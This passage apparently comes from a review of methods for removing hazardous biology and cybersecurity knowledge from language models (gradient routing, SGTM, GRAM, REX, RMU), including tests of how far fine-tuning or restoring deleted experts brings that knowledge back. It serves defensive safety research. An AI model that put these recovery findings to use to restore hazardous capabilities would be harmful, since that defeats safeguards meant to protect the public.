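Wang and colleagues came closest with a test on MMLU's miscellaneous category, which doesn't belong to any one subject. EMO's small subsets did worse on it than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers interpret this as evidence that groups of experts hold localised capabilities. The result suggests that a small subset lacks some general knowledge, but it doesn't show which subjects are missing or whether they could be recovered easily.

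The training rule also gives little reason to expect complete removal. Tokens in the same document must share a pool of experts, but the pools for different subjects can overlap. Pool sizes are drawn uniformly between 8 and 127, so an average document has access to slightly more than half of the routed experts. The shared expert and the attention weights learn from every document, including medical ones.

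Wang and colleagues mention switching off biomedical experts as a possible future way to prevent misuse. They have published both EMO and the matching standard model, so other researchers could run the missing test.

### Deciding which weights learn from a text

GRAM relies on a more direct form of control called gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. In an ordinary dense model, each training step adjusts every weight according to its gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

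new weight = old weight − η · m · gradient

Here η is the size of the training step. The mask m is 1 if the weight may learn from the text and 0 otherwise. The whole network can still process the text, but only the chosen part learns from it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California". Wherever the model had to predict that token, they let gradients pass through only one entry of the vectors between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network has started to specialise in something, it also picks up related material that nobody labelled.

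Absorption could make gradient routing useful when labels are incomplete, a common problem with data filtering. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to find hazardous biology caught 98% of it, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter classifier would discard less of the useful text but miss more of the hazardous text, and the model would learn from whatever the classifier missed.

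Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed stories about trees and forests to them, and deleted the neurons after training. Filtering those stories out of the training data was the standard to aim for when all the stories were labelled, but their method did better than filtering when only some were.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved weights. The method switches those weights off for text labelled as harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

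They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. Then they fine-tuned it on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained normally on everything. They did the same with two filtered models and one that had unlearned biology through RMU, which disturbs a model's internal vectors.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
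| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

This closely matches the definition of removal based on relearning effort, because SGTM needed at least as much text to relearn biology as the filtered models did. By the same measure, RMU mostly suppressed biology. However, SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level on general knowledge.

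Shilov and colleagues also measured how much information from unlabelled text leaked into the rest of the network in bilingual models that were supposed to lose Spanish. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

### GRAM's core and its modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to let a provider remove any of several subjects from a model after a single training run, whereas SGTM removes one subject. They started with an ordinary dense transformer and added small feed-forward networks to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, each of these modules was a tenth as wide as the layer's original feed-forward network, called the core.

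The output of a layer is a simple sum:

output = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the core and all modules

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of part i (the core or a module), and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The text's label determines which modules are on during training, and the provider chooses afterwards.

In an earlier version of their paper, Roland and colleagues called GRAM "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". But GRAM has no learned router and doesn't select experts token by token, so it isn't a standard MoE model. Its results show what deleting a module can achieve when labels control the learning, but we can't infer from them what would happen if someone deleted experts from a model such as Qwen3-30B.

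The table shows which weights learn from each kind of text. "Shared weights" means all weights outside the modules, including the core, the attention weights and the embeddings.

| Training text | Parts switched on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and sometimes one random module | Shared weights, and the random module if it is on |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module, and sometimes the shared weights |
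| Cybersecurity | Core and cybersecurity module | Cybersecurity module, and sometimes the shared weights |

Two settings control how often this happens. The first is the probability that a random module is switched on for general text. If this never happens, the core may work badly when a module is on, and if it always happens, the core comes to depend on the modules and works badly without them. Roland and colleagues set the probability to 20% in their main experiment.

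The second is the probability that text on a sensitive subject also changes the shared weights. GRAM used 50%, so the shared weights learned directly from about half of the virology batches. Its separation is therefore less strict than the word "module" suggests. But the virology module was also active during those batches, so it could take over much of the learning.

### Measuring performance in units of training

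Roland and colleagues convert each loss into the amount of training that would produce it, so that they can compare subjects fairly. The same increase in loss can correspond to much more training in one subject than in another, depending on how fast the loss falls as the model trains.

First, they train a normal model of the same size on all the text, including the sensitive subjects, and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these points:

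L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

L(s) is the loss after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are numbers chosen to fit the curve. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the normal model reached any given loss. The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = steps the normal model needs to reach the tested model's loss ÷ steps it needs to reach its own final loss

Suppose the normal model trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.50 on virology papers. Let s₀ be zero and α be 0.1. A second model, with its virology module removed, has a loss of 2.75. The normal model reached a loss of 2.75 after 100,000 × (2.50/2.75)¹⁰ steps, or about 38,600, so the second model's compute ratio is 0.39. If its loss were 2.60, the ratio would be 0.68. A model that predicted virology papers better than the normal one would have a ratio above 1.

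A good method should give a ratio close to 1 on the subjects the provider wants to keep and a low ratio on those it removes. But a ratio of 0.39 on virology doesn't mean that the model kept 39% of its virology knowledge, because early in training a model mostly learns grammar and common words, which lower its loss on any English text. Even a model that never saw a virology paper would have a ratio well above zero, so the useful comparison is again with a filtered model.

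### A test with children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on models with about 26 million parameters, trained on two million computer-generated children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules, including alien encounters and deadlines. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences of text from each removed topic.

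GRAM was compared with five other methods. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics. The adapter method trains a base model without the four topics, freezes it and adds a LoRA adapter for each topic. A variant fine-tunes a complete copy of the base model for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly when it reads unwanted text. The last method was DEMix. Filtering needed several times as much computation as the others. The table gives compute ratios, which should be high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

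| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering had nearly the same scores before relearning, and each gained about 0.09 from it. By this test, removing a module left no more knowledge of the topic than never training on that topic. MaxEnt returned almost to the normal model's level after relearning, which is typical of suppression.

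The adapters had lower ratios on removed topics than GRAM, but they were also worse at general stories. All the methods except filtering used the same total computation, which the adapter method had to divide between the base model and the adapters. DEMix had the lowest ratios on removed topics and gained little from relearning, because it had learned very little overall. It has no core that learns from all the text, so each expert had to learn basic English separately, some from a small share of the stories.

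The difference also appeared in the stories the models wrote. Roland and colleagues gave them an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The normal model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. GRAM wrote a similar continuation with its alien module switched on, but with the module removed it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

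How well GRAM separates topics depends on the probability that text on a removable topic is allowed to change the shared weights. Roland and colleagues varied this probability on the same stories.

| How often removable topics change the shared weights | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

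Training the shared weights and the modules together makes the model better at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. If the shared weights always update during training, retraining the model on a removed topic restores it almost completely, even though the module that trained alongside them is gone. A separate module therefore isn't enough to make a topic removable.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

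The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic text. General text made up 99% of the data, about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The remaining 1% consisted of papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Each of these four categories had about 40 million tokens and its own module. Lisp stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software.

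Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general text because a model never trained on reference lists or LaTeX formulas might predict virology papers poorly for that reason alone. They prepared both kinds of papers in the same way, so a difference in loss should mostly reflect the subject matter.

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering took five times as much computation because it required five separate models, one for general text alone and one for each of the four subjects, while GRAM required only one.

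For the relearning test, the researchers trained on their fixed sample of 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, which equals 1.3% of the text on the removed subject in the normal model's training data. They went through the sample up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

This is good evidence of removal, but only for a narrow kind of knowledge. Roland and colleagues assigned labels by dataset, so an educational web page about viruses counted as general text. The filtered models also learned from those pages. The experiment shows that removing a module can remove what a model learned from a collection of virology papers. To remove virology as a subject, a developer would also have to find and label the relevant web pages.

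Half a million tokens is also a small amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much to attack their filtered models. Shilov and colleagues also used more in their test on Wikipedia, but with a smaller model and a different method.

### Adapters did about as well

Adapters on a filtered base matched GRAM in several of the tests at 800 million parameters, including the relearning test. They also have the advantage that deleting an adapter leaves exactly the filtered model, because the base model never learns from the sensitive papers and its weights stay frozen while the adapters train. GRAM's shared weights have learned from some of the sensitive text, so developers can find out how much of it the weights retain only by testing.

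Roland and colleagues note that their experiment suited adapters, because each subject had little text and the models were trained on it only briefly. An adapter may be too small to learn a subject from a much larger collection of text. They also tried building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and adding ordinary small networks to a frozen base. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the type of module.

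GRAM did better than the adapters when several subjects were needed at once. Its four modules can be combined in 16 ways, so a provider could give a virologist one combination and a security company another. GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, while the adapters generally got worse when more than one was active. Roland and colleagues had never trained GRAM with all its modules on, and they don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

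This would let the provider of a hosted model serve every customer from one set of weights and switch modules on for those with permission. A developer publishing the weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first, as with Huang and Singh's private experts.

### When half the labels are missing

The experiments so far assume that every text has the right label. In a separate test on models with 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and the adapter method treat unlabelled text as general text, so their base models learned from about half of the sensitive papers. GRAM switches on the core and all the modules for unlabelled text and trains all of them on it.

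They then removed all the modules and adapters. On the sensitive subjects, where a lower compute ratio is better, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. With incomplete labels, deleting a module therefore removed more than filtering out all the text the developer knew to be sensitive.

The likely explanation is absorption. Labelled virology papers first train the virology module to respond to the subject, so its neurons are already active when the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper. In plain gradient descent, the change to a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activity. If a neuron in the module has an activity of 4 and one in the core has an activity of 0.5, the same error signal changes the first neuron's weights eight times as much. This makes the module more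 responsive to virology, so the next unlabelled paper changes it even more.

Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in their bilingual models, where unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. Roland and colleagues did not check the mechanism in GRAM and describe it as a hypothesis. To get a good result, they also had to make the core slightly smaller and the modules only an eighth of their usual width. The ratio of 0.60 was measured before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how easily fine-tuning would bring the subjects back.

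This result also makes filtered models a less reliable reference. If a filter misses half of the relevant text, the filtered model has still learned much of the subject, so a pruned or unlearned model could match it without having lost much.

### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and trained larger models on proportionally more text. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while the ratio on general text stayed near 1.

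They suggest that small models mainly learn features common to all English text, so a model trained without virology papers can perform nearly as well as one trained with them. Larger models also learn facts and terms found only in those papers. A larger model trained without the papers can't learn these from general text, so it falls further behind. If this is right, filtering and removable modules should both remove capabilities more effectively as models get larger.

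Larger models also resisted the relearning test better, partly because the attacker had half a million tokens regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of the text the smallest model would normally have seen on a subject, but about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker given more tokens for larger models might recover more.

The results at two and five billion parameters each come from a single run. The largest GRAM model also scored unusually well on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues traced this to a change in how their software combined updates from different texts. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.70. Such software details seem to affect how well a module learns more than how cleanly it can be removed.

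### Limits of the evidence

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them. Cybersecurity is probably an example. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting those papers. It would probably leave most of the programming skill that an attacker needs, though the experiment didn't test this.

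The main scores all measure loss. The researchers did not ask the models virology questions or have them find flaws in software. Loss usually predicts performance on such tasks fairly well, but average loss can hide whether a model has forgotten a few important facts or kept others. In a few example sentences, removing a module mainly made specialised terms harder to predict, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and barely affected ordinary words. This is consistent with the module having held knowledge of the subject.

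They also tested the models only as they came out of pretraining. Before release, developers normally train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This changes the shared weights and could strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. Even the largest GRAM model is small compared with current commercial models, and Roland and colleagues expect that adding the method to a large company's training system would take considerable work.

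GRAM also requires a developer to choose the subjects and start labelling text before pretraining, so it can't be used on the many MoE models that already exist. But Jin and colleagues apply a similar idea to finished models with REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into added experts and then deletes those experts.

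## REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into experts that are then deleted

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) gives an already trained MoE model a separate place for hazardous knowledge, which a developer can delete before release. GRAM builds in such a place during pretraining. Jin and colleagues add new experts to a trained model, train its router to send hazardous text to them, delete them, and then apply the unlearning method RMU to the remaining model. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%.

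Whether the reduction lasts depends on the order of fine-tuning and deletion. The public model scores 42.8% if the developer fine-tunes before deleting the experts, but the score returns to 63.0% if the fine-tuning comes after the deletion. An outsider with the published weights can only fine-tune after the deletion.

### Copying experts and steering text towards them

Jin and colleagues used the biology and cybersecurity documents that accompany WMDP as hazardous text, and educational web pages as ordinary text. They treated each subject separately on three models, for six settings in total. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 each have 40 layers with 256 routed experts, and Gemma 4 has 30 layers with 128. All three select eight experts per token.

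The method starts by counting how often the router selects each expert on the two kinds of text:

difference for expert i = share of hazardous tokens that select i − share of ordinary tokens that select i

Suppose the router selects expert A for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of ordinary ones. It selects expert B for 15% of hazardous tokens and 3% of ordinary ones. The difference is 2 points for A and 12 for B, so the method picks B. Ranking by hazardous text alone would pick A, a general-purpose expert with little specific to the hazardous subject.

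In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows. They kept the originals in the model but scaled them down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text, but setting the originals to zero would badly damage general ability.

The model then trains on both kinds of text under different rules:

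| Training text | Routed experts it can use | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Originals and copies | Copies and router |
| Ordinary | Originals only | Originals and router |

The attention weights, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. Ordinary text can't be routed to the copies, so only the originals process it. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the originals to fade because they are no longer trained on hazardous text.

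Two penalties steer the router. One applies when the copies receive less than 75% of the gate weight on hazardous text (65% for Gemma 4), or more than 2% on ordinary text. The other applies only to ordinary text:

penalty = max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)), averaged over all ordinary tokens

Here s is the eighth-highest score among the originals, which a copy would have to beat to be selected, and h is the highest score among the copies. If s is 1.50 and h is 1.45, the penalty is 0.05, and it disappears once h falls to 1.40. The finished model needs this 0.10 margin because nothing blocks the copies on ordinary text after training.

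On hazardous biology text, the copies' share of the gate weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On cybersecurity, which had far less training text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. But in the biology version of Intern-S2, the copies still received 20.2% of the gate weight on ordinary text, ten times the target.

"Relocating" only loosely describes some of these runs. In four of the six settings, including both for Qwen3.5, the researchers held the copies fixed, so hazardous text trained only the router. The copies kept the knowledge the original experts had at the start, and no knowledge moved into them later. The originals remain in the public model, weakened by the scaling and changed by training on ordinary text. Jin and colleagues do not report testing whether scaling them back up would restore hazardous knowledge.

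### Cleaning up with RMU

After deleting the copies, Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the remaining model. RMU acts on the vectors inside the network instead of on its predictions. It picks one early layer and minimises

loss = mean of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α · mean of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over ordinary tokens

Here h(x) is the layer's output vector for token x, and h₀(x) is that output before unlearning. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.

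Suppose the vectors have two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so RMU pushes the vector of every hazardous token towards (6, 8). If a token from a virology paper has the vector (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 25 + 36 = 61, which training reduces. Suppose also that the vector for an ordinary token has drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 1.5), a squared change of 0.25. With α at 100, this adds 25 to the loss, so training also pulls that vector back towards (3, 1).

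Once a hazardous token's vector is close to (6, 8), it carries little information about the text. Later layers may still store the relevant facts, but they no longer receive the input needed to retrieve them. Li and colleagues could not recover the unlearned knowledge with adversarial attacks or with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. But unlike fine-tuning, neither test changes the model's weights.

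REX's clean-up changes only the experts in three early layers, including the shared experts in most settings. In Qwen3.5, these are layers 7 to 9 of 40, and the other 37 layers stay as the deletion left them.

### Scores before any further training

The table shows scores, in per cent, for the original models and for the versions that had been through the deletion and the clean-up.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, after REX | MMLU, original | MMLU, after REX |
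|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 71.9 |

All the WMDP scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The biology version of Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The change of less than three points given in the abstract is between the model with the copies and the model without them.

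Much of this loss was in ordinary biology and medicine. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions, and Qwen3.5's score on them fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Its score on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The largest loss outside the target subject was in school mathematics, where the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4 dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning brought that score back to 69.9%.

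### How much the deletion contributed

Jin and colleagues also measured the intermediate models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of deleting experts from the effect of RMU. These are the WMDP biology scores:

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Trained with copies | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
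| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

Deleting the copied experts had its own effect, lowering Intern-S2's score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of original experts at random gave an average score of 78.9% over five attempts. MMLU was about 82% in both cases, so the copies mattered specifically for hazardous biology.

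But Intern-S2 still scored 64.3% after the deletion, which is 39.3 points above guessing. The original model scored 58.4 points above guessing, so about two thirds of that margin remained. Much of the knowledge was therefore outside the deleted experts, even though the router had been giving them most of the gate weight on hazardous text. With the copies gone, the router uses the original experts, which include the scaled-down versions of the deleted ones. In the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, the deletion only lowered the score from 49.6% to 48.1%.

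RMU accounted for most of the remaining effect. Applying it to the original models with the same settings, but without deleting any experts, produced biology scores within 3.7 to 14.9 points of the complete method's.

When Jin and colleagues added the copies back to the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training. They infer that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the copies. This can explain only part of the rise, because the same model scored 62.9% without the copies before RMU altered three of its layers. The copies probably also let hazardous text bypass the altered experts, so that later layers could use their own knowledge again. The experiment shows that anyone who obtained the deleted experts could immediately undo nearly all of the method's effect on Qwen3.5, so a developer would have to guard them carefully.

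The routing penalties and the block on ordinary text seem to have helped only a little. On Intern-S2, the score after the deletion was 64.3% with the full set of training rules and 68.4% when the only rule was a restriction on which experts each kind of text could change.

### Nine other unlearning methods

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine methods that adjust a model's existing weights, including RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference. Two others, WGA and SatImp, are forms of gradient ascent that concentrate on tokens the model still predicts confidently. NPO treats hazardous text as an answer to avoid, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. CEU trains the model towards its own predictions with the correct token left out. PDU makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as even as possible while keeping its loss on ordinary text below a limit.

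The researchers excluded any model that had lost more than half of its original score on one of four general tests. They fine-tuned the rest on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, in the same order, with the life-science parts of the data removed. This fine-tuning was meant to resemble the training that developers use to make a model a helpful assistant.

For REX, they put the copies back before this fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The table gives WMDP biology scores (%) for the original models, REX and the methods that were usable on all three models.

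| Method | Qwen3.5, before | Qwen3.5, after | Intern-S2, before | Intern-S2, after | Gemma 4, before | Gemma 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 83.2 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| REX | 32.4 | 42.8 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| PDU | 47.8 | 81.8 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 82.2 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 77.4 |
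| NPO | 76.4 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| SimNPO | 76.4 | 77.5 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

Before fine-tuning, several methods did well on at least one model, and two did better than REX on Gemma 4. After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest score on every model. It also had the lowest score in all three cybersecurity settings, though on Gemma 4 the next-lowest score was only 1.5 points higher.

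To express how much of a reduction survives, Jin and colleagues calculate a kept share:

kept share = (W_B − W_250M) ÷ (W_B − W₀)

W_B is the original model's WMDP score, W₀ is the score after unlearning, and W_250M is the score after the 250 million tokens. For Qwen3.5 on biology:

- REX kept (83.2 − 42.8) ÷ (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 ÷ 50.8, or about 80%.
- RMU kept (83.2 − 78.3) ÷ (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 ÷ 39.1, or about 13%.

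After fine-tuning, REX kept about 83% of its reduction on Gemma 4 but only 53% on Intern-S2. The kept share is useful only for methods that achieved a large reduction before fine-tuning. NPO lowered Qwen3.5's score by 6.8 points, and after fine-tuning the score was 7.2 points below the original, a kept share of 106%. For this reason, Jin and colleagues compare REX only with the two strongest baselines in each setting.

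Methods like RMU are hard to test fairly because their results depend heavily on the settings. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings of RMU either left a model unaffected or significantly harmed it. The size of the push, c, has to suit the model, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets it from the length of each token's original vector. Jin and colleagues searched for good settings for every baseline. In their results on Gemma 4, RMU got down to 29.2% with the settings chosen for the comparison, but only to 48.5% with those used in REX's clean-up.

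The choice of comparison methods is a larger weakness. None of the nine was designed to withstand fine-tuning, although the paper cites several that were. SEUF, which was designed for MoE models, is also missing. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps are too large for sampling error to explain. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. REX led the next-best method on biology by at least 19.5 points.

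### Fine-tuning before or after the deletion

The researchers fine-tuned the nine baselines in the form a developer would release, but they fine-tuned REX with its removable experts attached and deleted those experts afterwards. For REX, this tests whether a developer can turn a model into an assistant without bringing the hazardous knowledge back. It doesn't test what happens when someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it, because that person doesn't have the deleted experts.

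Jin and colleagues did run the second kind of test, but they report it as one row in a study of the method's components. They took the cleaned model without the copies and fine-tuned it directly on the same 250 million tokens. The WMDP biology scores were:

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
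| REX, fine-tuned after the deletion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone with the same settings, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

With fine-tuning after the deletion, the kept share falls from 80% to 40% on Qwen3.5, from 53% to 35% on Intern-S2, and from 83% to 51% on Gemma 4.

On two of the models, the scores after RMU and fine-tuning are almost the same as those after deletion alone. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after deletion and 63.0% after RMU and fine-tuning, while Intern-S2 scored 64.3% and 64.6%. The simplest reading is that fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU but not that of the deletion. Doshi and Stickland saw the same reversal of RMU in dense models. On Gemma 4, part of RMU's effect survived, since the model scored 55.7% after fine-tuning, well below its 70.2% after deletion alone.

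Jin and colleagues say attaching the copies helps because the router keeps sending them text related to the target subject, so most of what the model learns from that text is stored in the copies and deleted with them. The copies may also let the model handle such text well enough that training does little to repair the layers that RMU disrupted. If so, the developer's version still contains knowledge that RMU merely suppresses, and its low score would be a poor guide to what an outsider could recover from it. The paper reports no test in which that version was fine-tuned again after its copies were deleted.

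The abstract calls REX "the only one that preserves this removal under subsequent fine-tuning". This holds for a developer's own training. For published weights, the right comparison is between the baselines and REX fine-tuned after the deletion. REX still does better, with lower biology scores than the best baseline: 63.0% against 76.0% on Qwen3.5, 64.6% against 75.6% on Intern-S2, and 55.7% against 60.8% on Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, it leads by four to five points on two models and is level with PDU on Gemma 4. But the fine-tuning still reversed about half of the reduction in the biology score on Gemma 4, 60% on Qwen3.5 and 65% on Intern-S2.

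### A fourth model from the same laboratory

*Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies REX to another 35-billion-parameter MoE model, Safin-1. It adds 16 removable experts per layer to the original 256 and uses the same set for both subjects. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2%. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, it was 40.8% if the experts were attached during fine-tuning and 64.0% if they had already been deleted. With RMU alone and the same settings, the score rose from 56.9% back to 81.7%. The shares of the original drop that remained after fine-tuning were 90.0%, 40.0% and 3.4%, respectively.

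The developers then trained the model further, again with the experts attached, to resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers. After they deleted the experts, the biology score was 43.7%, so the reduction also lasted through a second kind of training. Fine-tuning after the deletion gave a result close to the one for Qwen3.5, so it is less likely to be an accident of a single run. Nobody outside the laboratory seems to have repeated the test yet.

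### Fine-tuning on biology text

All of this fine-tuning was mild compared with what a determined attacker would do. The three main models were fine-tuned to be useful assistants rather than to recover hazardous knowledge, and the data left out the life sciences. General instructions may still mention some biology, but they are unlikely to have taught Qwen3.5 enough to raise its score by 30 points. Most of that rise is better explained by old knowledge becoming usable again. By contrast, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained gained nothing on hazardous biology from fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

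After fine-tuning on data without life sciences, Qwen3.5 was still about 20 points below its original score. The gap may reflect knowledge that an attacker would have to teach the model from scratch, or knowledge that a small amount of biology text would bring back. It is unclear which, because Jin and colleagues report no fine-tuning on hazardous or life-science text and had no comparable model that had never learned the subject.

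## What expert pruning does to refusals and factual reliability

REX deletes experts to take away unwanted capabilities. Ordinary pruning can also take away useful ones, such as refusing dangerous requests or reporting drug concentrations correctly. An engineer who prunes a model for coding won't see these losses in the coding scores. Researchers have measured how pruning affects factual reliability in some detail, but they have much less evidence on refusals. In the most detailed refusal study, researchers ran fewer experts per token but didn't delete any from the model.

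### Why the pruning scores overlook refusals

Calibration data for a specialised coding or medical model contains few requests that the model should refuse, so an expert that matters mainly for refusing looks unnecessary.

Suppose expert R contributes an average of 3.0 per token it processes in dangerous requests but only 0.2 in code, while expert C averages 0.5 in code. In 100,000 tokens of code, the router selects R 200 times and C 10,000 times, so R contributes a total of 40 and C a total of 5,000. An engineer would delete R before C whether the pruning rule uses the average, as REAP does, or the total.

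How much pruning weakens refusals depends on how concentrated they are in particular experts. If refusals relied equally on every expert, pruning would probably weaken them about as much as the model's other abilities. *MESA*, a method for spreading safety behaviour over more experts, is based on the observation that safety capabilities concentrate in a few experts. The paper also reports that models route safety-related text more unevenly than general text. If so, losing a few experts could weaken refusals a lot while barely affecting other abilities.

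### A safety score that hardly moves

Few pruning studies report any safety score. Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, do. Their method, MAESTRO, records which expert in one layer follows which expert in the layer before while the model generates text. From these counts it builds a table P of transition probabilities and finds the long-run shares π that satisfy

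πᵀP = πᵀ

In each layer, MAESTRO deletes the experts with the smallest πᵢ, the fraction of routing time that expert i receives. The calibration data was 250 examples from SlimOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, so the pruned models were not meant to be specialists.

The safety score combines three tests. Winogender tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people in various occupations, TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and Moral Stories tests judgements about right and wrong actions. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Of the methods in the table, HC-SMoE merges similar experts and the others delete experts. Mosaic Pruning needed too much memory to run on Qwen3-30B.

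| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, 25% cut | GPT-OSS-20B, 50% cut | Qwen3-30B, 25% cut | Qwen3-30B, 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.17 | 58.17 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
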